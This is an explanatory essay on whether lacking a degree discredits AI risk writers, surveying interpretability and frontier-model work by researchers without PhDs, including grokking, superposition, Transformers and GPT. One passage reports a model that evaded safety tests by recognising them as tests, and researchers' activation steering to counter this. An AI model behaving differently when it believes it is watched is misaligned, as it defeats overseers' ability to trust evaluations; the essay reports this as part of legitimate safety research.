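# Researchers without degrees in machine learning and AI safety, and what they show about credentials

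## What does it mean to dismiss an AI risk writer for lacking a degree?

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer who has argued for more than two decades that powerful artificial intelligence could, and probably will, kill everyone on Earth. He helped found AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their makers want, and he started the Berkeley non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He has no degree, and Time describes him as a decision theorist who attended neither high school nor college.

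Accounts differ slightly on when Yudkowsky left school, but they agree that his formal education stopped before high school. According to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a September 2025 New York Times profile, he left after eighth grade because of chronic health problems, never went back, and taught himself computer science. Gareth Watkins (2025), drawing on Yudkowsky's autobiography in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, wrote that he stopped at eleven, after some form of burnout. American pupils usually finish eighth grade at thirteen or fourteen.

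In online arguments about AI risk, people regularly cite Yudkowsky's lack of a degree as a reason to ignore him. Those who find this unfair can point to Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and a leading figure in the study of how neural networks work internally. He built that career without a university degree, as stated in the title of the podcast interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*. They can argue that if Olah can do first-rate AI research without a degree, lacking one cannot disqualify Yudkowsky.

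Whether this works depends on what the objector meant, and people who object to Yudkowsky's schooling mean quite different things by it.

### Degrees, credentials and credentialism

A credential is a formal or institutional mark of competence, such as a degree, a fellowship or a post at a known laboratory. The category is wider than degrees, and Olah's case shows why the difference matters. He won a Thiel Fellowship, a programme that the investor Peter Thiel set up to pay young people to work on their own projects instead of attending university. In the interview Olah recalls that the adults around him had been unsupportive and "totally came around" once he had $100,000 to go and work on things. His own explanation is that unusual choices get much easier when a third party has vouched for you. So Olah had no degree, but he did have a credential, and he thinks it helped. (Thiel also put early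 money into Yudkowsky's institute, as Watkins mentions, though few people would count that as a mark of competence.)

The degree at issue is most often the PhD, the highest research degree that universities award. A doctoral student spends several years on original work under a supervisor and then defends a thesis before examiners. A PhD is evidence of a person's research training, whereas peer review is a check on a particular piece of work. A journal or conference sends a paper to other researchers in the same field, who look for errors and advise the editors whether to publish it. Somebody with no degree can get a paper through peer review, and a professor can post unreviewed work on a blog. Yudkowsky has no PhD, and his best-known writing, a body of blog posts and a 2025 book for the general public, did not go through academic review either. Critics sometimes treat these two complaints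 as one.

Most of the counterexamples come from two kinds of technical work, interpretability and building frontier models. Interpretability is research into what the internal parts of a neural network compute. Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. Both kinds of work produce papers, code, experiments and trained models that other people can inspect and test. A self-taught AI risk writer instead argues in public about catastrophic risk from AI, having learned the subject outside any degree programme.

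The idea of "credentialism" is older than the quarrel over AI. Its best-known academic treatment is *The Credential Society* (1979), by the American sociologist Randall Collins. Collins argued that employers in the United States had raised their educational requirements over the twentieth century much faster than jobs had become harder, and that people learned most of the skills they needed at work. He thought schooling mainly gave people a shared culture and access to jobs, and that professions such as medicine and law used educational requirements to keep their numbers down and their incomes up. As more people earned degrees, each degree gave its holder less of an advantage, so employers began asking for higher ones. Collins wanted to stop employers from requiring degrees at all.

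That is a theory about who gets jobs, and it applies only partly to the question of whom to believe. Even if Collins was right that a doctorate teaches little of what a job requires, having one could still be evidence of competence if the people who finish tended to be more able or more persistent before they started. For arguments about AI, it is more useful to define credentialism narrowly, as giving a degree more weight than it merits as evidence of a person's competence. Under that definition, giving a degree some weight is not a mistake, and showing that someone has given it too much requires some idea of the right weight.

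### Three strengths of dismissal

A credential-based dismissal rejects or discounts a claim because the person making it lacks a relevant degree. It comes in at least three strengths.

The strongest form of this dismissal is the claim that nobody without a relevant degree can be right about AI risk, so nobody needs to read what such people write. A single counterexample would refute this claim, and Olah is one if the claim covers AI research in general.

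If the bar covers only claims about catastrophe, Olah does not refute it, because his achievements are in interpretability. A strict counterexample would be a person without a degree who was right about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and nobody can yet name one whom both sides would agree was right. The narrower bar still fails. Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell are both eminent computer scientists with doctorates, but LeCun thinks fears of extinction are misguided and Russell takes them very seriously. Each has many admirers without degrees who share his opinion, so whichever of the two is closer to the truth, some people without degrees are too.

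A weaker and far more sensible version of the objection treats the missing degree as a reason for doubt when the reader cannot judge the work. Sceptics in forum debates about Yudkowsky concede that where an idea comes from should not matter in principle, but argue that everyone takes some account of it in practice, or there would be no point in peer review. They add that Yudkowsky's ideas would change a great deal if true, yet have had much less academic scrutiny than most scientists would want before entertaining anything so drastic. Academic training also pushes people to learn things outside their personal interests, which somebody who studies alone can skip. The sceptics conclude that it is reasonable to be wary of a theory of advanced AI from people with narrow and informal training in the subject.

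People who make that argument have also used it, though less heavily, against Nick Bostrom, a philosopher with a doctorate from the London School of Economics. So the complaint is less about lacking a degree than about lacking training in the relevant field, and it would also apply to many people with PhDs.

The everyday comparison is with medicine, where hardly anyone would consult a clever friend about a sore throat instead of a doctor, and nobody calls that snobbery. Defenders of self-taught writers reply that a doctorate in machine learning is weaker evidence of relevant expertise. They argue that doctors find out whether their patients recover, while a student can spend six years earning a PhD in machine learning without having to consider whether an AI system might escape human control, and much of what the student learns has no obvious bearing on that question. This is a fair reply,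 but it only casts doubt on whether a doctorate shows good judgment about AI risk, and gives no positive reason to trust someone who doesn't have one.

Counterexamples do little to weaken the reason for doubt, because it is a claim about how often people are right. Suppose that 60 of every 100 technical claims by people with doctorates hold up, compared with 20 of every 100 by people without them. The second group would still supply enough counterexamples for a long list, but a reader who couldn't check the claims would do better to trust the doctorate holders. Olah's career shows that the figure for people without degrees is above zero, which a careful sceptic doesn't dispute. To weaken the sceptic's rule, a defender would have to show what share of the people without degrees who attempt this work do it well.

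The rule applies only when the reader cannot assess the work, a condition its users tend to forget. Somebody who has read Yudkowsky closely can accept or reject his reasoning on its quality, which is a better ground than his schooling. Stating the condition resolves much of the disagreement. Defenders of self-taught writers will often agree that a person without the time or skill to look into a question should lean towards people with relevant training. They object when people who could assess the work themselves invoke the same rule.

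The weakest form of the dismissal uses a degree only as a tiebreaker. When two essays on AI risk seem equally careful but reach opposite conclusions, the reader favors the one whose writer has a doctorate. Examples of excellent work by people without degrees can't refute this practice, because the reader considers the degree only after judging the essays equally good. The practice would be unjustified if a degree added no information once the reader had seen the work.

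People rarely say which of these they mean, and the ambiguity helps both sides. A critic can write as though lacking a degree were an absolute bar and, when challenged, claim to have been talking only about probabilities. Defenders use Olah as a counterexample to the absolute bar, then carry on as if they had also answered the reason for doubt.

### What published critics have objected to

Forum commenters openly use Yudkowsky's lack of a degree as an argument against him. This argument is harder to find among critics who publish under their own names, even when their tone is contemptuous.

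Watkins's essay, published in the New Statesman on 28 October 2025, says that Yudkowsky is not "a serious person" and that treating him as one harms everybody. His schooling comes up only once, when Watkins mocks him for presenting himself in his autobiography as an extremely clever boy. Watkins's main objections are that the book is as much science fiction as polemic, that Yudkowsky has the wrong admirers and associates, and that his real subject is his own fear of death. A degree would not have answered these objections. Watkins also admits to having no idea whether AI will one day kill us all, so the essay does not rebut Yudkowsky's main claim. The New York Times profile that DT Next reprinted likewise reports that some people write Yudkowsky off as an extremist or a crank, and attributes this to the bluntness of his message.

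In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier reviewed the same book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, and criticized its argument. Collier found it less coherent than the pair's earlier writing, with examples that do not quite make sense and premises that they never fully explain. The only qualifications Collier questions at the outset are Collier's own, because Collier knows the debate too well to guess how the book will strike a newcomer. These objections would be just as strong or weak if Yudkowsky had a doctorate.

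A different worry is that people defer too much to Yudkowsky's opinion. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an essay for the effective altruism community, agrees that misaligned AI deserves extremely serious attention, perhaps more than any other threat to human survival, and notes that many other experts are also very concerned about it. The essay objects that readers infer too much from the fact that Yudkowsky in particular expects doom, and that exaggerated estimates lead people to set their priorities badly. Since other experts share the concern, dismissing Yudkowsky for lacking a degree doesn't dispose of the claim that AI is dangerous. People with relevant degrees also make that claim, though they disagree with one another.

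In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (September 2026), the psychologist Steven Pinker turned down a public debate with Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who often writes about AI risk. Alexander had accused Pinker of making or spreading personal attacks, including that people fear AI because they are male, that their unconventional lifestyles make them untrustworthy, and that they are paranoid. Pinker answered that he had never called Alexander names. He stood by calling most of the doom scenarios "preposterous" and insisted that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. Although the quarrel is largely about what counts as a fair attack, none of the charges Pinker quotes concerns degrees.

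The most instructive case is that of Jacob Coxon, who had relevant work experience. He worked on a technical team at OpenAI for more than two years and then at Anthropic, about three years in all, before telling the television presenter Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. Opponents understated his experience. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, reported that people had made false claims about how long Coxon worked at Anthropic, and called it absurd that someone had described him as an entry-level employee. Marcus still disagreed with Coxon. He thought Coxon could testify to what people inside the two companies believe, but that some of his other claims were "out of his expertise" and that viewers had no need to worry about the scenario he described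 to Cooper.

Marcus was sorting claims by subject rather than ranking people by degree, and this weakens the case of those who defend self-taught writers as well as those who criticize them. If three years of technical work at two leading laboratories do not make Coxon an authority on extinction, then Olah's success in interpretability may do little to make anyone else an authority on that subject, especially Yudkowsky, who has not done that kind of work.

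The argument from Olah and people like him therefore depends on two separate questions. The first is what their careers prove about degrees, which depends on what they achieved, how many of them there are, and how much a reader who can examine someone's work still learns from knowing whether they have a degree. The second is whether any of that applies to people who write about AI risk, as opposed to people who build and study AI systems.

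## What have interpretability researchers without a PhD or a degree contributed?

Chris Olah dropped out of the University of Toronto about a year after he went there to study mathematics, according to *Who is Chris Olah?*, a Fortune profile (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He left because he wanted to help defend an acquaintance who was facing bogus criminal charges, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that has interviewed him. He then began doing machine learning research on his own. From 2015 he spent three years at Google Brain, then led OpenAI's interpretability team until 2020, and now leads interpretability research at Anthropic.

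Neel Nanda has a mathematics degree from Cambridge but no PhD, so his career counts only against the idea that AI research requires a doctorate. At 26 he was running a safety team at Google DeepMind, according to tmfnk's podcast summary *Neel Nanda on Leading a Google DeepMind Team at 26 (Part 2)*. He and Olah both work in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to recover the steps of a network's computation from the numbers inside it.

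### Reading image networks

A neural network is made of layers of neurons that do simple arithmetic. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a single number, called its activation. Training sets the weights automatically, so the people who build a network don't decide what any particular neuron will respond to. When Olah started at Google, most researchers were trying to make networks more powerful, and few were studying what the neurons had learned to do.

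Feature visualisation is one way to find out what a neuron responds to. The researcher picks a neuron and starts from an image of random noise. A program calculates how a tiny change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, nudges every pixel in the direction that raises it, and repeats this hundreds of times. Without constraints, this mostly produces static that activates the neuron but doesn't look like anything. Researchers therefore require, for instance, that the image still activate the neuron when shifted or rotated a little. The final image shows what the neuron responds to most strongly, such as a curve at a certain angle or a dog's snout.

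According to 80,000 Hours, Olah helped create the DeepDream images at Google Brain. These came from running a similar process on ordinary photographs, which filled with eyes and animals. Alexander Mordvintsev, a Google engineer, started DeepDream. He, Olah and Ludwig Schubert wrote the 2017 article *Feature Visualization*.

The Circuits project, which Olah led at OpenAI, went beyond picturing what excites a neuron and tried to explain how the neuron detects it, by reading the weights between neurons. For example, a car detector in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, got its strongest inputs from earlier neurons that responded to windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights from the window neurons were positive at the top of the detector's field of view and negative at the bottom, and the weights from the wheel neurons were the reverse, so the detector responded to windows above wheels.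 *Zoom In*, the 2020 article that set out the project, has six authors, one of whom, Gabriel Goh, has a doctorate.

Goh is also the first author of the 2021 paper on multimodal neurons, which Quiroz-Gutierrez credits to Olah's team. The team studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects images with text, and found neurons that each responded to one concept in several forms. One responded to Spider-Man in a photograph, in a drawing and as a written word. Because such neurons respond to text as well as images, CLIP could classify an apple with a handwritten "iPod" label as an iPod. OpenAI had released versions of the model, so outsiders could test this themselves.

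### Storing more features than neurons

Many neurons did not fit this pattern. The most famous one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Olah and his colleagues proposed that networks store more features (properties of the input, such as the presence of a wheel) than they have neurons by representing each feature with a combination of neurons, an arrangement called superposition.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out to show that this can happen. They built networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network was trained to compress a list of numbers, one per feature, into a shorter list and then reconstruct the original. One experiment compressed 20 features into 5 numbers. The team generated the data, so they knew what the features were. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise took a random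 value between 0 and 1. Errors on each feature counted 0.7 times as much as errors on the one before it, so training favored the earlier features.

The network computes h = Wx and then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where x is the original list, h is the compressed list and x′ is the reconstruction. W is a grid of weights, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU is the most important part of this computation, and the smallest possible case shows why.

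A network can store two features in one number by storing the first minus the second. If the first is 0.8 and the second is zero, it stores 0.8. To rebuild the first feature, it uses the stored number unchanged. To rebuild the second, it flips the sign to get −0.8, which ReLU turns into zero. Both answers are right, but without ReLU the second would have been −0.8. The scheme fails when both features are active. If they are 0.8 and 0.5, the network stores 0.3 and rebuilds them as 0.3 and zero. But if each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the other, both are active in only one in 400 inputs.

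The trained networks behaved this way. Without ReLU, the network kept the five most important features and dropped the other fifteen. With ReLU, it did the same as long as the features were usually active. As the team made the features active less often, the network kept more than five, at first in opposite pairs like the one above and then in more complex geometric arrangements.

The paper has sixteen authors and an unusually detailed statement of their contributions. Olah suggested the toy model and wrote most of the first draft, and Nelson Elhage ran the basic experiments. Martin Wattenberg, then affiliated with Harvard, introduced a version in which the errors can be calculated exactly, and Jared Kaplan contributed a way of rewriting the error, which the mathematical analysis relied on. Wattenberg, Kaplan and their co-authors Dario Amodei and Roger Grosse have doctorates. Olah's part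 was central, but the paper is poor evidence of what someone without a degree can do alone. He is the sole author of *The Next Five Hurdles*, a note on open problems published in Anthropic's bulletin *Circuits Updates* (2024), whose readers are asked to treat its contents like a colleague's informal remarks at a lab meeting.

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic findings of the toy result from an early draft, using code they wrote themselves, so the evidence for it does not depend on anyone's standing. The Redwood researcher was a research intern. At DeepMind, Tom McGrath also found an exact solution for the case of two features and one slot. His solution included an arrangement that had surprised the original team, in which both features point the same way instead of opposite ways.

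### Adding on a clock face

Nanda's best-known research concerns a much stricter kind of explanation, in which the researcher writes down the whole algorithm a network has learned. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this for a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

The network's task was addition modulo 113. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock, so 10 + 4 = 2 modulo 12. Modulo 113, there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 different sums. The team trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the test sums, because it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call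 this delayed jump "grokking".

By studying the network's weights and activations, Nanda found that it was treating numbers as angles. On an ordinary clock each hour is 30°, so ten o'clock is 300° and four hours is 120°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, or two o'clock. The network holds each angle as a sine and a cosine, and it combines them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

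cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

For ten and four, the first line gives (0.5 × −0.5) − (−0.866 × 0.866) = −0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5. The second gives (−0.866 × −0.5) + (0.5 × 0.866) = 0.866. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, as they should be.

To turn the angle back into an answer, the network then scores every candidate c by computing cos(a + b − c), using a third identity and numbers it already has. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others.

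| Candidate c | Angle of c | cos(a + b) × cos c + sin(a + b) × sin c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60° | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.866 × 0.866 | 1 |
| 3 | 90° | 0.5 × 0 + 0.866 × 1 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 240° | 0.5 × −0.5 + 0.866 × −0.866 | −1 |

On a dial with 113 positions, the runner-up would score 0.998, very close to the right answer's score of 1. The network gets around this by using five dials that turn at different speeds. Adding 1 moves their hands 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a full turn. When the network adds up the scores, those from all five dials peak at the right answer and largely cancel out elsewhere.

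The researchers might have read this neat explanation into the numbers, so they tested it with ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a network's computation and measuring the effect. They measured the network's loss, which is lower the more confidently it gives right answers. The intact network had a loss of 0.24 millionths, compared with about 4.7 for blind guessing among 113 answers.

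Removing any one of the five frequencies made the loss much worse. Removing everything else cut the loss by 70%, so the parts that the explanation left out were slightly hurting performance. The team also replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas, which raised the loss by 3% and did not change accuracy. Finally, they erased the ten directions in the neurons' combined activity, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, that were supposed to carry the answer. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than guessing.

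Knowing the algorithm also let them track how it developed. They measured how well copies of the network saved at different stages of training did using only the five frequencies. The clock method began to form after about 1,400 passes and was in place by about 9,400, before performance on the test sums had visibly improved. Test performance jumped afterwards, as weight decay, a training rule that penalises large weights, removed the memorised answers.

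Nobody needs to know Nanda's education to check any of this. The code and the trained networks are public, and a reader with some trigonometry and some Python can delete a frequency and see whether the answers get worse. The paper even contains a small slip that makes the point. Where it first sets out the cosine identity, it prints cos a × cos a instead of cos a × cos b. For ten and four that gives 1 rather than 0.5, which would put the hand at twelve o'clock. A pocket calculator is enough to catch this, and a doctorate would not have made the line correct. (The identity appears correctly later on, and the experiments don't depend on the misprint.)

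This is also closer to individual work than anything of Olah's described above. The paper lists Nanda as the primary research contributor and credits him with reverse engineering the network, though he had help. Tom Lieberum, also an independent researcher at the time, had built a minimal version of the experiment and noticed the repeating patterns inside it. Lawrence Chan, at Berkeley, checked the analysis on other small networks and did much to shape the writing. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor with a doctorate, suggested the idea of progress measures and helped to edit.

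Nanda had not done a PhD, but he had received supervision at Anthropic, most notably from Olah, who had no degree. In the acknowledgements, Nanda writes that the investigation would never have happened without the mentoring he got there.

Nanda also reported a result in a blog post he wrote alone, which he summarises in a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*. Wattenberg and colleagues had trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They found that it kept track of the board, but that a simple linear test could not read the position from its activations. This looked like evidence against an assumption behind most of Olah's work, that networks store features as directions in their activations. Olah argued that the network might be using different features from the ones the researchers had looked for, a prediction that went against the evidence at the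 time and could easily have failed. Nanda investigated and found that the network recorded each piece as "mine" or "the opponent's" instead of black or white. Once he looked for those features, the linear test worked.

The addition result has lasted. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review, describes grokking as the controlled setting where researchers have most fully demonstrated progress measures. It also reports that later researchers explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one, and used that account to predict new behaviour, which experiments then confirmed. But the network was tiny and its only task was addition. Nanda and his co-authors warned that the analysis had taken much manual effort and that their measures would not transfer to other tasks.

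### What has changed since

For a few years the field's main plan was to undo superposition. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, including Olah as last author, used a sparse autoencoder to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer language model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. By May 2024 Olah's team had done the same with one of Anthropic's most advanced models and could alter its behaviour by switching features on or off, which TIME's *Chris Olah* (2024) called a breakthrough. That year Nanda and his DeepMind colleagues released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models (Innovators Under 35, *Neel Nanda*, 2025).

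Nanda has since lost much of his faith in that plan. In his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he said his team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and learned little in the first half of the year, when it judged the autoencoders by how well they reconstructed a model's activity. The team learned more once it tried them on practical tasks. The autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but much simpler methods beat them when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

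His favourite example came from Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4.5 model had shown no misbehaviour in safety tests because it could tell that they were tests. Researchers recorded the model's activations on prompts about being in a test and on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference between the two while the model ran. This seemed to stop it from recognising the tests, so the researchers could measure its behaviour again without having to reverse engineer anything.

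Nanda and seven colleagues made this the DeepMind team's policy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post published the same month. The team would work directly on problems that matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) and measure its progress on tasks it could test today. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he used to see a low chance of interpretability being "an incredibly big deal" and now sees a high chance of it being a medium one.

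Superposition has also been challenged, partly by Nick Cammarata, who helped introduce it. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata revisits an example found with Olah in 2019 and published in *Zoom In*. In InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons, and the two had interpreted this as storage, with later neurons recovering the car from the combination. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. The network's last layers were hard to interpret mainly because of flaws in its design. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same training data and model size, 99–100% of last-layer neurons became easy to interpret.

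That misreading stood for more than six years in a public article about a widely studied network, so people don't always check a result even when they can. The missing degree is hard to blame, though, because Goh, who has a doctorate, co-wrote the article, and many researchers with doctorates built on it.

Work on language models supports the same conclusion. Arora, Wu, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons give as sparse a description of a model as sparse autoencoders do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of the neurons they studied had one dominant function, though some combined unrelated ones.

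Anthropic published its own work returning to the study of single neurons in November 2026, without Olah as an author. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on safety tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

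These findings don't undermine the experiments in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which showed that small networks pack in extra features when the features are rare. The step from toy networks to real ones is less well supported, and Elhage and colleagues said at the time that it was "very unclear" what would generalise. Olah has continued to work on the subject. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats a related problem, superposition in a network's weights, as a central obstacle to understanding how a whole model works rather than how it handles one example.

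Anthropic's interpretability team has followed DeepMind's in turning to more immediate problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team used to aim mainly to understand fully how networks work, but now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more of what it is doing.

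## Who built frontier models without a PhD or a degree?

Several people without doctorates did central work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Noam Shazeer helped design the type of network that nearly all of these models use. Alec Radford was lead author of the paper that introduced GPT, and Keller Jordan led the development of a faster way to train such models. People who cite these researchers to argue against credentialism tend to treat them as one group, although they lack different credentials.

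Yudkowsky has no degree, and Olah started one but didn't finish it. Some researchers have a degree in another field. Jared Kaplan, who worked on the superposition paper, has a doctorate in physics. Others, like Nanda, have a bachelor's degree in a relevant subject and lack only the PhD. Nanda studied mathematics and took exams in it for years, so his success is weak evidence of what people who left school at thirteen can do.

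### Noam Shazeer and the Transformer

Shazeer studied mathematics and computer science at Duke University from 1994 to 1998 and earned a bachelor's degree. He then started a graduate programme at Berkeley, but soon left without finishing it and joined Google in 2000. He also had another impressive credential, a gold medal with a perfect score at the 1994 International Mathematical Olympiad.

In 2017 he and seven colleagues at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the Transformer. Earlier language networks mostly read a passage one word at a time and carried forward a running summary. A Transformer processes all the words of a training passage at once, which suits modern chips, and uses a mechanism called attention to draw information for each word directly from other words.

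For every word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Take the word "bank" in "she rowed to the bank". The network multiplies the query for "bank" by the key for each word, entry by entry, and adds up the products. A high total marks a relevant word, perhaps "rowed" in this case. The network then turns the totals into weights that sum to 1 and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. In symbols:

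attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of each key, and softmax turns totals into weights. Dividing by √d stops the totals from growing with the length of the lists. Without it, almost all the weight could go to one word, leaving little for training to adjust.

The paper has a note on who did what. Shazeer proposed this scaled form of attention and running several copies of it side by side so that each can detect different patterns. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing the older networks with attention, and Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first working models. Vaswani and another co-author, Łukasz Kaiser, had doctorates. Aidan Gomez was a 20-year-old intern who had not yet finished his bachelor's degree.

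Shazeer was also lead author of a 2017 paper on mixture-of-experts models. An ordinary network uses all its parameters (its adjustable numbers) to process every word. Shazeer's team instead gave a layer many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that scores the experts for each word and runs only the few with the highest scores. With 64 experts and two chosen per word, the layer can store 32 times as much as it uses for any one word. The team built models with up to 137 billion parameters, which was very large for the time. The co-authors included Geoffrey Hinton, Jeff Dean and Quoc Le, who all have doctorates, and Hinton had co-written a 1991 paper on the basic idea of mixing experts.

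Shazeer later left Google to found the chatbot company Character.AI and returned in 2024 as part of a licensing deal worth about $2.7 billion. In June 2026, while co-leading Google's Gemini models, he announced that he was moving to OpenAI, as ITWeb reported. His new job is to lead research on model architecture, according to Pokee AI's *Transformer Co-Inventor Shazeer Joins OpenAI, Erasing Google's $2.7B Bet*.

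### Alec Radford and GPT

Radford has no PhD, but accounts conflict on whether he has a bachelor's degree. He entered Olin College, a small engineering school near Boston, in 2011. There he and his friend Slater Victoroff did well in online machine learning contests and founded the company Indico with two other students. Pressman (2023) reports in the Boston Globe article *How a couple of Olin College students helped spark the AI chatbot* that the founders then dropped out. Le Random, a publisher on generative art, instead describes Radford as a dropout "for a time" who graduated from Olin with a bachelor's degree.

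Both accounts could be right if Radford went back to finish, though nobody seems to have reported when he did. Pressman interviewed Victoroff and an Olin professor, and the college hosts a copy of the article on its website. This is good evidence that Radford left, but it doesn't rule out a later return. Radford did not comment for the article. For now, it is safest to say that he has a bachelor's degree at most.

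Radford's first well-known research came from Indico. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) improved a method in which one network makes images, another tries to tell them from real ones, and both get better by competing. Luke Metz had just graduated from Olin, and Soumith Chintala worked at Facebook's AI lab under Yann LeCun. When Nvidia's chief executive demonstrated the method in April 2016, he credited it to LeCun's lab. Chintala told Pressman that Indico had largely developed it and that he had been an adviser. The mistake was an innocent one, since Chintala did work for LeCun, but it dismayed Indico's staff, and Victoroff thinks it was a big reason Radford left Boston.

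Radford joined OpenAI in 2016 and described the job as "similar to joining a graduate program". The next year he trained a network to predict the text of Amazon reviews and found that one of its neurons tracked whether a review was favourable, although nobody had labelled the reviews. This suggested that a network could learn useful things about language just from predicting text.

In the 2018 GPT paper, *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues applied that idea on a larger scale. At the time, researchers usually trained a model for a language task on hand-labelled examples. These were expensive and scarce, while unlabelled text was plentiful, so the team split training into two stages.

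In the first stage, called generative pre-training, a 12-layer Transformer read more than 7,000 unpublished books, including adventure, fantasy and romance novels, and learned to predict each next token (a word or part of a word). At every point it assigned a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Training adjusted its weights, written Θ, to make this sum as large as possible:

L₁ = Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

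Here uᵢ is the token that came next in the book, and k is the number of earlier tokens given to the model. Because of the logarithm, raising the probability of the right token from 1% to 10% counts as much as raising it from 10% to 100%, so the model is penalized heavily for giving the right token a probability near zero. Its final perplexity was 18.4, which means it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens.

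The second stage, fine-tuning, adapted the model to a particular task with labelled examples. The team added one output layer and rewrote each task as a line of text, so that the rest of the network's design could stay the same. To choose between two endings for a story, for example, the model read the story with each ending in turn and scored both versions. Three passes through the labelled examples were enough for most tasks.

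The model beat the best previous results on 9 of 12 datasets. These are some of them, with one of the failures.

| Dataset | What the model had to do | Previous best | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story Cloze | Choose the right ending for a story | 77.6 | 86.5 |
| RACE | Answer reading questions from school exams | 53.3 | 59.0 |
| CoLA | Judge whether a sentence is grammatical | 35.0 | 45.4 |
| MultiNLI | Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 80.6 | 82.1 |
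| RTE | The same, with only 2,490 examples | 61.7 | 56.0 |

Radford and colleagues also tested which parts of the design mattered. When they skipped pre-training, the average score on eight tasks fell from 74.7 to 59.9. Replacing the Transformer with an older kind of network cut it to 69.1. Keeping next-token prediction as a secondary goal during fine-tuning did not help overall, since the average rose slightly, to 75.0, when they dropped it.

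In another experiment, the team gave the model tasks without any fine-tuning. To classify a film review as favourable or unfavourable, they added "very" to the end and compared the model's probabilities for "positive" and "negative" as the next word. Results on such tasks improved steadily as pre-training went on. Later GPT models, and the chatbots built on them, could do many tasks from a written request alone.

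Other researchers had already pre-trained language models and fine-tuned them, as the paper acknowledges. The OpenAI team added the Transformer and a much wider range of tasks. Radford's three co-authors, Karthik Narasimhan, Tim Salimans and Ilya Sutskever, all have doctorates, and the paper doesn't state who contributed what. The best testimony about Radford's role comes from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who also left university without a degree. According to Pressman, Brockman has credited Radford with the initial breakthrough behind ChatGPT and said that OpenAI let Radford do whatever he wanted.

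Radford was also lead author of the 2021 paper on CLIP, the model in which Goh, Olah and their colleagues found the Spider-Man neuron. CLIP learned from 400 million images and the text that accompanied them online. One network turned each image into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each caption. Each round of training compared every image with every caption in a set of 32,768 pairs, about a billion combinations. Training made the lists more alike for the true pairs and less alike for the rest.

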